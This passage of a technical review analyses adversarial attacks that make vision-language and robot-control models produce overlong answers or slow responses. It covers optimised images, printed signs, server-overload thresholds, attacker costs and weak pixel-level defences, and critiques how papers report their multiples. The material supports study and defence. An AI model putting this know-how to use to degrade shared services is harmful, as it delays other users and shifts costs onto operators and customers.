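Han and colleagues then tested the four best texts on 3,000 new road images. The developer's prompt called for a one-sentence driving decision. The table gives response time as a multiple of the clean time, followed by the 95th-percentile delay for attacked samples.

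| Model | Four texts, road images | Long delays (added seconds) | Printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 1.15 to 2.24 | 29.5 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 1.81 to 3.11 | 69.5 | 2.06 |
| Gemma3-27B | 2.25 to 6.96 | 36.7 | 2.03 |

The size of the slowdown depends on the text's wording. In a separate test on 100 images, an unrelated text about evening classes left response times within 4 per cent of normal. An instruction to reason step by step slowed Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL by about a third and Gemma3 by a factor of 3.5. One of the optimised texts slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75 on those images, far more than on the full set, so the average depends heavily on which scenes are tested.

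For the last column, the researchers printed a text on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from a camera mounted on a small robot vehicle in an office. They repeated each measurement three times. This attack is the only one of the four tested through a real camera, but the scene was static. The researchers write in their ethics statement that they did not test attacks on real robotic systems, and the vehicle apparently only carried the camera. They measured response times but set no deadline and recorded no failed manoeuvre or collision.

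These models would be too slow to steer a car even without an attack. In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds to answer with the harmless text and 47.7 with the optimised text. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 114 metres in the first time and 660 in the second. In Gu and colleagues' formula, T already exceeds D for any urgent decision. The attack matters more when the model makes slower decisions, such as choosing a route or the next step of a task, and a faster system handles braking and steering.

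### Robots that move without writing

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and an instruction into movements, and short delays can make them fail. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot arms on handling objects that moved at 10 centimetres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent on one task, but only from 86.5 to 74 per cent on another.

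Part of the problem is that the robot acts on old pictures. If it carries out H actions from each prediction and the model takes as long as L actions to respond, the average age of the picture behind an action is

(H − 1)/2 + L

measured in actions. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each, a delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the average age from 100 to 200 milliseconds. A robot that waits for each prediction also has to pause, which spoils tasks that need continuous motion, such as pulling open a moving drawer. Computing the next prediction during the movement avoids the pause, provided the robot has enough planned actions left. An attack that added several seconds would probably use them up.

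It is unclear how an attacker would add those seconds. The three main models that Wen and colleagues tested predict a short sequence of actions by refining random noise. They produce no written answer to prolong, so an image that suppresses the EOS token would have little effect.

Most published attacks on VLA models instead stop the robot or make it do the wrong thing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made images that caused three models to stop acting and ignore later instructions, with an average success rate of 76.2 per cent. A frozen robot may fail to move when it needs to, but the model does no extra work, so Gu and colleagues separate such attacks from latency attacks in their September 2026 survey. They count only the reflection backdoor as a latency attack on an embodied system. The printed sign also qualifies by their definition, and the evidence for it is stronger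 because Han and colleagues measured time directly.

VLA models that write out their reasoning before acting are a more likely target, since each movement has to wait for the text. *TacitVLA* (2026) removes this wait. The model learns from written reasoning in training, but the part that chooses actions never reads the reasoning for the current step. The model can therefore write while the robot moves, or skip the text on tasks that don't need a written memory. It matched the success of a version that reasons first, at up to 3.4 times lower latency. The tests did not include attacks, but a sign that provoked long reasoning would be much less able to delay such a robot.

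## How to read the published multiples

Papers on these attacks usually sum up their results in one figure. Gao and colleagues report that Verbose Images made answers 7.87 times as long. Ni and colleagues report that JPPO raised BLIP-2's latency more than 36.6 times, and *ChronoPatch* reports that its patches lengthened one model's answers by 320 per cent, to 4.2 times the clean length. These figures can't be ranked, even after conversion to the same unit, because each depends on the length of the clean answer, the output cap and the averaging method as well as on the attack.

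### Short clean answers give large multiples

On MS-COCO, JPPO multiplied response time by 47 on BLIP-2, which normally writes about eight words, and by only 5.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which normally writes about 80. But it added almost the same amount of time on both models (19.2 seconds on BLIP-2 and 19.4 on Qwen2.5-VL), and it added twice as much energy use on Qwen2.5-VL (4,513 joules against 2,257). It therefore used more of an operator's resources on Qwen2.5-VL, despite the smaller multiple.

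The multiple is also unstable when the clean answer is very short. The 36.6 in the abstract is BLIP-2's result on ImageNet, where attacked answers took 20.2 seconds and clean ones took 0.55. On MS-COCO, attacked answers took slightly less time, 19.6 seconds, but the multiple is 46.6 because clean answers took only 0.42 seconds. There is no obvious reason for clean answers to take longer on ImageNet, since the captions were shorter there, and ImageNet photographs with random noise took only 0.43 seconds. Dividing by 0.43 would give a multiple of 47 on ImageNet too, so about a tenth of a second in the clean measurement accounts for the whole gap between the two figures.

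The wording of the question also affects the multiple. InstructBLIP's clean answers averaged 12 tokens in the tests by Luo and colleagues, 64 in those by Gao and colleagues and 86 in those by Fu and colleagues. An attack that always made this model produce 512 tokens would have a multiple of about 43, 8 or 6, depending on whose tests were used.

Some multiples compare the output with something other than the answer to a clean input. Gu and colleagues give the example of ReasoningBomb, an attack on text models that write out their reasoning. Its reported factor of 286.7 is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. The attack produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries did.

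### The cap limits the multiple

No answer can be longer than the output cap, so the largest possible multiple is the cap divided by the clean length. Gu and colleagues therefore advise that, when an attack reaches the cap, its multiple should be attributed to the configuration as much as to the attack. The table compares the largest possible multiple with the measured one in five tests on MS-COCO. The JPPO row comes from the runs with greedy decoding, for which Ni and colleagues counted tokens.

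| Attack and model | Clean tokens | Cap | Largest possible multiple | Measured multiple | Share of cap used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images, BLIP-2 | 9 | 512 | 58 | 26 | 44% |
| Verbose Images, InstructBLIP | 64 | 512 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 27% |
| JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 | 512 | 6.2 | 6.2 | almost 100% |
| ChronoPatch, Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 | 1,024 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 92% |
| ChronoPatch, InternVL3-8B | 244 | 1,024 | 4.2 | 4.2 | almost 100% |

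ChronoPatch's multiple of 4.2 on InternVL3 is the highest the test allowed, while the 26 on BLIP-2 is less than half the possible maximum. The share of the cap is a better way to compare attacks on the same model, but only if the cap is also the same, because in tests by Fu and colleagues, Verbose Images used a much smaller share of a high cap than of a low one.

Ni and colleagues also tested JPPO on BLIP-2 with six different caps. Response time on MS-COCO was 3.9 times the clean time with a cap of 32 tokens, 10 times with 128, 47 times with 512 and 94 times with 1,024. The same method on the same model can thus produce a published multiple of about 4 or 94, depending on the cap the operator sets.

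Checking the output cap also catches mistakes in secondary sources. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that Verbose-Text Induction produced more than 10,000 output tokens from a single query, but the tests in the Verbose-Text Induction paper capped output at 1,024 tokens.

### Two averages of the same results

The 7.87 for Verbose Images combines four models with very different multiples:

| Model | Clean tokens | Attacked tokens | Multiple | Weight in the 7.87 |
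|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.03 | 318.66 | 31.8 | 8% |
| BLIP-2 | 8.82 | 226.72 | 25.7 | 7% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.79 | 140.35 | 2.2 | 50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.29 | 321.35 | 7.1 | 35% |

Gao and colleagues averaged the lengths first and then divided, which gives 251.77 / 31.98 = 7.87. Dividing first and then averaging the four multiples gives 16.7. On ImageNet the two methods give 8.56 and 16.9.

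The first method is a weighted average of the multiples r_k:

mean attacked length / mean clean length = Σ w_k · r_k

where w_k is model k's share of all the clean tokens. Models that already write a lot count most, so InstructBLIP, on which the attack was weakest, supplies half the weight. In the second method every model counts equally, and the two models with tiny clean captions pull the average up.

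Both calculations are legitimate. The first gives how much more text a service would produce if it ran all four models equally often, and the second gives the average effect per model. No single model came close to 16.7, so the four separate multiples are more informative than either average. The two methods also give different multiples for time, 6.2 and 13.3. MiniGPT-4 has 74 per cent of the weight in the 6.2 figure, largely because its research code was slow.

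Even for a single model, a published percentage may not match the paper's own averages. *ChronoPatch* reports a 48 per cent increase in response length for BLIP-Large on MS-COCO, but its mean lengths, 22.7 tokens without the attack and 29.9 with it, give an increase of 32 per cent. The mistake may be in the 29.9 figure, because response time also rose by 48 per cent, and the length increases on two other photo collections, 41 and 42 per cent, are in line with their mean lengths. The paper also gives two length increases for Qwen3-VL on MS-COCO, 133 and 111 per cent. The second matches a test in which patches covered 3 per cent of the picture instead of 5, but one table lists it alongside the increase in response time from the main test.

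### Verbose Images in other hands

Verbose Images is the usual baseline in this field, so several groups have rerun it. The table shows their results for two models on MS-COCO, with average response lengths for clean and attacked images.

| Tested by | Steps | Decoding | Cap | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1,000 | nucleus | 512 | 9 → 227 (26 times) | 64 → 140 (2.2 times) |
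| Ni and colleagues (words) | 1,000 | nucleus | 512 | 8 → 212 (25 times) | 50 → 130 (2.6 times) |
| Fu and colleagues | 300 | greedy | 1,024 | not tested | 86 → 332 (3.9 times) |
| Luo and colleagues | 5,000 | greedy | 1,024 | 8 → 933 (about 110 times) | 12 → 1,004 (about 85 times) |

Ni and colleagues kept the original number of steps, sampling method and cap, and closely reproduced the original result. They also found large effects on MiniGPT-4 (6.0 times, originally 7.1) and on two models that the original study did not include, Qwen2.5-VL (3.1 times) and LLaVA-NeXT (2.7 times). The multiples differed much less between GPUs than the times in seconds did. For example, MiniGPT-4's attacked answers took 67 seconds on the original A100 and 22 seconds on an RTX 3090.

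They measure length in words, while the cap and most other papers use tokens. In the runs where they counted both, a word was about 1.15 to 1.25 tokens. The difference in units hardly affects a ratio, but it means their 212 words on BLIP-2 are slightly longer than the original 227 tokens.

*ChronoPatch* reports very different results because it restricted every method to 5 per cent of the picture's area. Under that limit, Verbose Images lengthened BLIP-Large's MS-COCO captions by only 4 per cent, but LLaVA-1.5's by 58 per cent, InternVL3's by 60 per cent and Qwen3-VL's by 84 per cent.

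The 4 per cent figure is compatible with the 32-fold increase that Gao and colleagues found on BLIP, because they attacked a smaller version of the model, whose clean captions were less than half as long, and could alter every pixel. But the new test shows that the attack can lose most of its effect when confined to a small patch. That limit suits ChronoPatch, which was designed for it.

### Decoding and the spread between pictures

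The difference between two attacks can also depend on how the model picks its tokens. Ni and colleagues tested JPPO and Verbose Images on BLIP-2 with MS-COCO. Under nucleus sampling, the setting of their main tests, JPPO produced answers 76 per cent longer than Verbose Images did. The difference was 34 per cent with greedy decoding, 22 per cent with top-k sampling and 18 per cent with beam search. Beam search brought JPPO's answers close to the length cap, which may have hidden part of the difference there, but the cap doesn't explain the small difference under top-k sampling.

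A ratio of averages also hides how much the result varies from picture to picture. On BLIP-2, answers to Verbose Images averaged 212 words with a standard deviation of 176, so a typical answer was much longer or shorter than the average. With JPPO, answers averaged 373 words with a standard deviation of 98. This difference in variability would matter to an attacker who can send only a few requests.

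### How researchers estimate time and energy

Very short responses are hard to time. In *ChronoPatch*, JPEG compression left the length of BLIP-Large's MS-COCO captions practically unchanged but apparently cut response time by 12.6 per cent, and random noise apparently cut it by 13.3 per cent. Any change of that size on this model could be measurement error, including the 11.5 per cent increase the paper reports for VLMInferSlow. The reported times are averages of three runs per input. Gu and colleagues warn that repeated timings of one input measure only the machine's noise, and that the sample size is the number of different images.

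Energy figures are even rougher, because Ni and colleagues read the GPU's power draw only once, at the end of each answer, using NVML, Nvidia's GPU monitoring library. They averaged the readings from three runs and multiplied that average by the average response time. They describe the product as a proxy for comparisons within their own setup, and say that Verbose Images used the same kind of reading. A proper measurement would add up the power over the whole response, including prefill.

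Dividing the reported joules by the reported seconds gives the average power, which varied between conditions. For BLIP-2 on MS-COCO, it was 160 watts for clean requests, 119 for JPPO and 92 for the optimised prompt with an unaltered picture. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, had found nearly constant power. The lower power under JPPO explains why its energy multiple on BLIP-2 (34.5) is well below its time multiple (46.6). On Qwen2.5-VL, the energy multiple (5.8) is higher than the time multiple (5.2). Because power varies this much, a difference of 10 or 20 per cent between two attacks' energy multiples is weak evidence that one uses more energy.

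The original Verbose Images figures work out to a power draw of only 32 watts for MiniGPT-4, on a GPU that Nvidia rates at 250 watts or more. Either the slow code left the GPU idle most of the time, or the readings came after the GPU had finished working.

### One request at a time

The main tests of all three attacks measure a single request on an otherwise idle GPU. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it attributes all of the GPU's time and energy use to one user. On a busy server, batching reduces the GPU time and energy each request uses per output token, but it reduces the amount used to read the input much less.

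In the laptop example with Gemma-3-4B, a 1,000-token answer took 8.4 times as long as a 100-token one, because writing took 12.5 seconds instead of 1.25, plus a fixed 0.27 seconds in both cases. If batching cut each request's share of the writing time to a tenth and left the rest unchanged, the totals would be 1.52 seconds for the long answer and 0.39 for the short one, and the multiple would fall to 3.8. The actual reduction depends on the server and the batch, but a multiple measured on an idle machine probably overstates the increase in computing time on a busy one. It also leaves out the time that requests spend waiting in a queue.

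### What a comparable report should state

Gu and colleagues propose reporting rules that would remove much of this confusion. They ask researchers to compare each attacked input with its own clean version, on the same hardware and settings, and to report the clean value whenever it is small. For shared services, researchers would give the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of response time under load. They would also report the resources the attacker needs, separating the one-time work of building the attack from what each request uses, and counting failed attempts. The problems above suggest also reporting the cap on answer length, the share of answers that reached it, the decoding method, the exact question, the averaging formula and how power was measured.

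JPPO's result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B can be reported this way. The test used MS-COCO photographs, nucleus sampling, a 512-token cap and the clean prompt "Describe this image." The attack raised the average answer from 80 to 441 words, response time from 4.6 to 24.0 seconds on an otherwise idle RTX 3090, and estimated energy from 946 to 5,459 joules. Building one attack took 3,555 seconds and about 154,000 joules, about as much energy as the attack adds over 34 uses. Ni and colleagues report all these numbers, but not percentiles for the response times or the share of this model's answers that reached the cap.

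## When a long answer harms other users, and who pays for it

Tests that send one request at a time cannot show how an attack affects other users. It affects them only if they share the hardware and the long answer takes something they need, such as a place in the queue, memory or computing time. Whether it does depends on how the server batches requests and how much spare capacity it has.

### Why other users need not wait for a long answer

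A GPU generating a single answer leaves most of its computing power unused, so servers process many requests in one batch. In static batching, all the requests in a batch start together, and new requests wait until the longest answer is finished. Suppose a batch holds 16 requests, and 15 need answers of 100 tokens while one needs 1,000. The 15 short answers finish after 100 steps, but their slots stay empty for the next 900.

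With continuous batching, the server checks after every step whether an answer has ended and, if so, gives its place to the next request in the queue. In the same 1,000 steps, the other 15 places can serve 150 answers of 100 tokens. The long answer still takes up one of the 16 places, but no other request has to wait for it to end.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that this makes existing latency attacks largely ineffective against modern servers. They ran the text model Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with batches of 16 requests on a 48 GB data-centre GPU. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes text models repeat themselves. Even when 50 to 75 per cent of the requests were hostile, the other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7 per cent. Each later token in their answers took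 about 5 milliseconds (7 per cent) longer, because at each step the GPU has to read the KV cache of every request in the batch.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound. On a server with B places, one hostile request raises another user's expected time to first token by at most

T_prefill / B

where T_prefill is the time the server needs to read the hostile request's input. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the increase is at most 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer does not appear in the bound.

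The bound holds only while the server has enough memory and uses less than 1 − 1/B of its capacity, or about 94 per cent with 16 places. The capacity limit arises because one long answer leaves B − 1 places for all the other requests. Longer hostile answers make this condition harder to meet, because each one keeps its place for longer. An attacker who keeps sending them occupies more and more places, until ordinary requests have to queue for the rest.

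### When the memory is full

The same LoopLLM attack did much more harm in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. It raised the mean time to first token for ordinary users of Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and the 99th percentile from 0.27 to 58 seconds. Text also reached them at less than a third of the normal speed. During the attack, the server interrupted running requests 1,104 times to free memory, which it never did under normal traffic. The KV cache must therefore have filled up, so the bound no longer applied.

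By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first one in the queue needs more memory than is free, smaller requests behind it have to wait too. Interruptions also waste work because the server often discards the interrupted request's cache and has to recompute it later.

*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) models this process mathematically. A request that fits into memory when the server admits it may outgrow the available space a few hundred tokens later. A server that checks only currently free memory can admit too many requests, and in the worst case the resulting interruptions reduce its throughput by almost half. The losses are greatest when all answers have the same length, because they then tend to reach their largest size together. Attacks that drive every answer to the output cap produce answers of equal length, although ordinary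 requests in between could keep them from peaking at the same time.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack around the memory limit. It raised the mean wait to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B. Some existing attacks also caused long waits in their tests. ExtendAttack, which makes a model reason at length, raised the mean wait from 0.13 to 10.6 seconds on Gemma3-12B and from 0.08 to 13.3 seconds on a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Engorgio had almost no effect on waits on any of the three models.

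The harm to other users also depends on the serving software. When SGLang, another open-source serving program, admits a request, it reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens, so requests for long answers can exhaust its memory allowance before the memory is physically full. On SGLang, LoopLLM alone led to mean waits of 12.7 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 267 seconds on Gemma3-12B. The description "largely ineffective" is therefore too broad, because long answers can do other users a great deal of harm once the server runs short of places or memory, even though they do little before then.

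There is little public evidence of how often commercial servers run short of cache space. Wang and colleagues passively observed one production service, which ran a 235-billion-parameter model on two groups of eight GPUs. Its cache was between 0.2 and 63 per cent full as traffic varied, so more than a third was always free.

All these tests used text-only requests, although Gemma3-12B can also read images. An image adds input tokens, which lengthen prefill and take up cache, but the argument does not depend on the input being text.

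### Four workers and a few hostile requests

Ni and colleagues sent images to VLMs and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They ran four copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on its own GPU and all sharing one queue, and sent enough ordinary requests to keep them busy 80 per cent of the time. Then they added JPPO's altered images and prompts. On MS COCO, they reported that the system became overloaded when hostile requests made up 4 to 5 per cent of the total. For BLIP-2, the threshold was 0.5 to 0.75 per cent.

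A short calculation gives the same thresholds. Let s be the hostile share of all requests and A the amplification in response time. For every ordinary request there are s/(1 − s) hostile ones, and each of them takes A times as long. The total load is therefore

0.8 · (1 + A · s/(1 − s))

When this exceeds 1, requests arrive faster than the workers can finish them. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for s gives

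s = 0.25 / (A + 0.25)

For JPPO on Qwen2.5-VL, A is about 5.2, which makes s about 4.6 per cent. The table gives the threshold for several kinds of request. Ni and colleagues measured only length for Gemini, so A is the median increase in length there.

| Requests added to a system that is 80% busy | A | Calculated threshold | Range given by Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 1 | 20% | none |
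| JPPO, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.07 | 19% | none |
| Verbose Images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 | 9.6% | 9 to 10% |
| JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2 | 4.6% | 4 to 5% |
| Verbose Images, BLIP-2 | 29 | 0.86% | 0.75 to 1% |
| JPPO, BLIP-2 | 47 | 0.53% | 0.5 to 0.75% |

The low thresholds apply to attacks crafted using the target model. If an attack transfers as weakly as Ni and colleagues found on Gemini, the attacker would need almost as many requests as someone sending ordinary photographs.

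The close agreement between the last two columns does not confirm the formula, because Ni and colleagues used the same formula to decide which settings were overloaded. They applied it to their mean response times and counted a load of 1 or more as overload, rather than waiting for a queue to build up. They also report that 1,000 JPPO requests on MS COCO add 6.6 hours of GPU time on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 1.8 hours for Verbose Images. The JPPO figure works out at 24 extra seconds per request instead of the 19 in their main tests, and would put the threshold at 3.9 per cent, just outside their range.

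When 4 per cent of requests to Qwen2.5-VL were hostile, slightly below the threshold, the 95th percentile of ordinary users' response times was 1.9 times its normal value. On BLIP-2, a hostile share of 0.5 per cent raised it 56-fold. BLIP-2 normally writes a caption in 0.4 seconds, so a request stuck behind a hostile one can easily wait many times that long.

In a further test on Qwen2.5-VL, Ni and colleagues replayed traffic in which 5 per cent of requests were hostile, or about 2.2 a minute among some 42 ordinary ones. They measured a load of 1.04, meaning that work arrived 4 per cent faster than the system could process it, and 95th-percentile latency rose 43-fold. At that rate, the 5,500 requests in each run arrived over about two hours, enough time for the excess to build up a wait of about five minutes. A longer run would have produced a larger multiple, because the queue keeps growing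 for as long as the overload lasts.

When a server is near full capacity, a modest increase in demand can cause long delays. Gu and colleagues cite GateDrain, an attack on systems that pass some inputs from a local device to a shared cloud model. It raised demand on the cloud model 2.16-fold, but 99th-percentile latency for other users rose between 2.3-fold and 12.8-fold, depending on how the requests were spaced.

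### How both results can hold

An appendix to the JPPO paper gives one reason for the difference. Ni and colleagues switched off continuous batching, so each of the four workers handled one request at a time, and a malicious request blocked a quarter of the system for about 24 seconds. On the server that Wang and colleagues first tested, the same request would have taken one of 16 places on a single GPU.

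Batching lets each GPU handle several requests at once. If the time per token does not change much, the load formula applies to places in the batch as it does to workers, so at 80 per cent load the same share of hostile requests would fill the server. The attacker would have to send more requests to reach that share, up to 16 times as many with 16 places per GPU, because the server also handles more ordinary requests.

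The amount of spare capacity probably explains the rest. If ordinary requests use a fraction u of the capacity, the threshold becomes

s = k / (A + k), with k = (1 − u)/u

With an amplification of 5.2, the server reaches capacity when hostile requests make up 4.6 per cent of all requests if ordinary requests use 80 per cent of the capacity, 16 per cent if they use half, and 43 per cent if they use a fifth. For a hostile share of 75 per cent to cause no lasting queue, ordinary requests could use at most 6 per cent of the capacity. LoopLLM's amplification in the first test may have been different, but a server that absorbed so many hostile requests must have had plenty of spare capacity, so the small delays measured there are a poor guide to delays on a server that is nearly full.

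No way of scheduling requests can remove this limit. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, prove that the backlog grows without end once requests arrive faster than a certain rate, whatever order the server handles them in. In their tests on real GPUs, the predicted rate was typically within 10 per cent of the measured one. Their model treats memory as the scarce resource, so the rate depends on how much cache each request occupies and for how long. For a request with S input tokens, read in a single step, and T output tokens, the total is

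S + S·T + T(T + 1)/2

where one unit is the cache entry of one token, kept for one step. The last term grows with the square of the answer's length. After 300 input tokens, an answer of 500 tokens uses 7.8 times as much as one of 100 tokens, although it is only five times as long.

If ordinary requests already take up 80 per cent of this capacity, the server is overloaded once 3.1 per cent of requests are attacks that produce 500-token answers. If only the time in the batch counted, the threshold would be 4.8 per cent. A batching server that is short of memory can therefore be overloaded by a smaller share of long answers than a server that handles requests one at a time, even though the batching server handles far more requests in total.

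Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues sent adversarial images to a server with continuous batching, which commercial services are likely to use.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

A provider that charges by the token passes the cost of a long answer on to the customer who requested it. With greedy decoding, JPPO made Qwen2.5-VL write an average of 511 tokens per answer. At $1.50 per million output tokens, an example price used by Wang and colleagues, a thousand such answers would cost 77 cents. The attacker would pay this bill, so Ni and colleagues conclude that on a fully metered service the attack may mainly increase the attacker's own expenses.

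However, the bill does not reflect the delay to other users. The LoopLLM attack that made ordinary users of Qwen3-8B wait 12 times as long took 295 requests and cost 80 cents by the researchers' estimate.

With a flat-rate subscription, the attacker pays the same amount however long the answers get, and the provider bears the extra cost up to the plan's usage limit. On a free service, the provider bears all of it. A company that runs a model for its own staff similarly bears the cost of their requests. Ni and colleagues consider JPPO most relevant to services like these, where the sender does not pay the full cost of a request.

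The provider loses more in capacity than in electricity. Based on figures from Ni and colleagues, 1,000 JPPO requests on Qwen2.5-VL add about 1.2 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy but 5 to 7 hours of GPU time. In that time, the same GPU could have answered between 4,000 and 5,000 ordinary requests one after another.

The cost can also fall on someone other than the attacker or the provider. For example, an online marketplace might use a model to describe every photograph its sellers upload, and pay the model's provider by the token. The marketplace then pays for any extra length a seller's image causes. Because the marketplace also writes the prompt, a hostile seller can ask for a long answer only by writing the request into the picture. An altered image is therefore more useful against the marketplace than against a chatbot, where the attacker can type any request.

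The marketplace's potential loss depends on how well the attack works and on the output cap. Suppose sellers upload 100,000 photographs a day and each description takes 200 tokens. At $1.50 per million tokens, output costs $30 a day. If 1 per cent of the photographs made their descriptions 82 per cent longer, the increase ChronoPatch reported on GPT-5, the daily bill would rise by 25 cents. If the same 1,000 photographs each caused a loop of 25,000 tokens, about the longest that LingoLoop produced on a small open model with a relaxed cap, they would add $37.50 and more than double the bill.

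Attackers can also post images online for other people to use, as in the Hidden Tail scenario. The people who ask a model about such an image, or their provider, then pay for the extra output. On a metered service, users could pay for special tokens that the interface never shows them.

### What the attacker spends

An attacker has to spend energy and GPU time building an altered image before it can affect anyone else. Averaged over MS COCO and ImageNet, one JPPO input for Qwen2.5-VL took 147 kilojoules to build and added about 4.2 kilojoules per use, so it took about 35 uses to add as much energy as the attacker had spent. Building the input took 3,355 seconds of GPU time and each use added 18 seconds, so it took 186 uses to match the GPU time.

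The gap between the two figures may come from the energy measurements. The reported energy for building the input works out to an average power of 44 watts, while the same card drew about 228 watts when answering the finished request. The optimisation repeatedly computes gradients and generates full answers, so 44 watts seems too low. At 228 watts, building the input would have used about 770 kilojoules, and the attacker would have needed about 180 uses to break even.

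The next table gives the number of uses needed on all five models, calculated from the costs that Ni and colleagues report.

| Model | JPPO, by energy | JPPO, by GPU time | Verbose Images, by energy | Verbose Images, by GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 22 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35 | 186 | 97 | 792 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 120 | 360 | 375 | 1,618 |
| InstructBLIP | 70 | 107 | 247 | 209 |
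| MiniGPT-4 | 91 | 109 | 164 | 167 |

JPPO usually breaks even after fewer uses than Verbose Images because each use adds more time and energy. The break-even point also depends on the machine. For Verbose Images on BLIP-2, the original measurements by Gao and colleagues put it at about 220 uses instead of 29, mainly because each use added less energy on their GPU.

An attacker who wants to delay other users may not care about breaking even. The two-hour overload on Qwen2.5-VL took about 275 hostile requests. An attacker could have built a single JPPO input in less than an hour and sent it 275 times, but a service that stores answers to repeated requests could handle the copies with almost no computation. Building 275 different inputs would have taken about 256 hours on one GPU.

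Comparing text-only attacks, Wang and colleagues estimate that plain requests for long text cost 100 to 500 times less than optimised prompts and produce answers of comparable length. An attacker who can write the prompt therefore has little reason to optimise an image, unless the service refuses obvious requests for long answers or shortens its replies to them.

### Evidence from real services

Both Wang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues measured delays only on their own servers. Wang and colleagues observed a production service but sent it no attacks. Ni and colleagues sent JPPO inputs to two commercial services, but in small numbers and never several at once, so the tests could not show any effect on other users.

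Zhang and colleagues illustrate the risk with the overload that followed the launch of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to their survey, heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation needed for the model's long reasoning exhausted capacity and disrupted the service. They cite a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They present the case as an overload that happened without an attacker, and it involved no adversarial images.

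## Defences that alter the image or the decoding

An operator can change an image before the model reads it, change how the model picks its tokens, or look for signs of an attack. The tests described here come from papers that propose attacks, so their authors had little reason to search for the best defensive settings. Gao and colleagues, who developed RECITE, noted in 2025 that researchers had rarely studied defences for VLMs. They cite one defence framework, PD³F, which is for text models.

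### Disturbing the pixels

An attacker tunes an altered image to the exact values the model will receive, so small changes to those values may break the attack. JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail. Random resizing and padding shift the pattern relative to the image encoder's patches. Quantisation rounds colours to fewer levels. All of these take far less computation than generating an answer.

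*ChronoPatch* tests four such transformations on Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the increases over clean pictures.

| Transformation | Added length | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111% | 142% |
| Random resizing and padding | 68% | 75% |
| JPEG compression | 59% | 67% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 61% |
| Quantisation | 45% | 50% |

Quantisation removed 59 per cent of the added length, but this shortened the whole answer by only 31 per cent because the normal part remained. The timing results are less reliable, since the 142 per cent figure without the defence seems to come from a test with larger patches.

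Ni and colleagues tested more defences, nine in total, on five models and found smaller effects. The defences include three strengths of JPEG compression, two of quantisation, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. Another cleans the prompt by removing extra spaces, runs of symbols and repeated phrases. The table shows how much some of the defences reduced the response length, time and energy use of an attacked request, averaged across the three measures.

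| Defence | JPPO | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.5% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Resizing and restoring | 8.7% | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| Quantisation to 5 bits | −2.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 7.4% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 1.5% | 15.6% | 24.5% |
| Median filter | 7.2% | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| Prompt cleaning | 5.8% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Average of all nine | 5.0% | 11.7% | 17.5% |

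These reductions are small compared with what a perfect defence would achieve. Restoring the clean answer would have cut the energy use of Verbose Images on MS-COCO by 51 to 95 per cent, depending on the model. A perfect image defence against JPPO would still leave the optimised prompt in place. Judging by the prompt-only attack, removing the pixel changes would cut JPPO's energy use by 22 to 46 per cent.

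Quantisation to 5 bits does little because it leaves 32 levels, about 8.2 brightness steps apart, so a pixel value that the attacker has changed by 8 steps will land on a different level 97 per cent of the time. With 4 bits, the levels are 17 steps apart. The same change moves the value to another level only 47 per cent of the time, but each move is then 17 steps. The average change is 8 steps in both cases, so rounding makes the attacker's pattern coarser and noisier without removing it.

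The averages also combine very different results across models. On BLIP-2, 4-bit quantisation cut the resource use caused by JPPO by 30.5 per cent and the median filter by 26.3 per cent, but blurring raised it by 9.3 per cent. On the other four models, the nine defences cut it by an average of only 1 to 5 per cent.

### Cleaning a prompt with nothing to clean

The results for prompt cleaning cast doubt on the rest of the table. Cleaning the prompt apparently cut the resource use caused by Verbose Images and LingoLoop by 11 and 21 per cent, but neither attack alters the prompt. The prompt is a short instruction such as "Describe this image", or empty on BLIP-2, and contains no repeated phrases or runs of symbols to remove.

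The cleaning may have removed line breaks from the models' prompt templates, which could have made images optimised for the exact template less effective. The defended and undefended runs may also have differed for an unrelated reason. The eight image transformations cut the resource use caused by the same two attacks by an average of 12 and 17 per cent, so they did no better overall than the cleaning, which should have had no effect. Part of their apparent benefit may have the same unknown cause.

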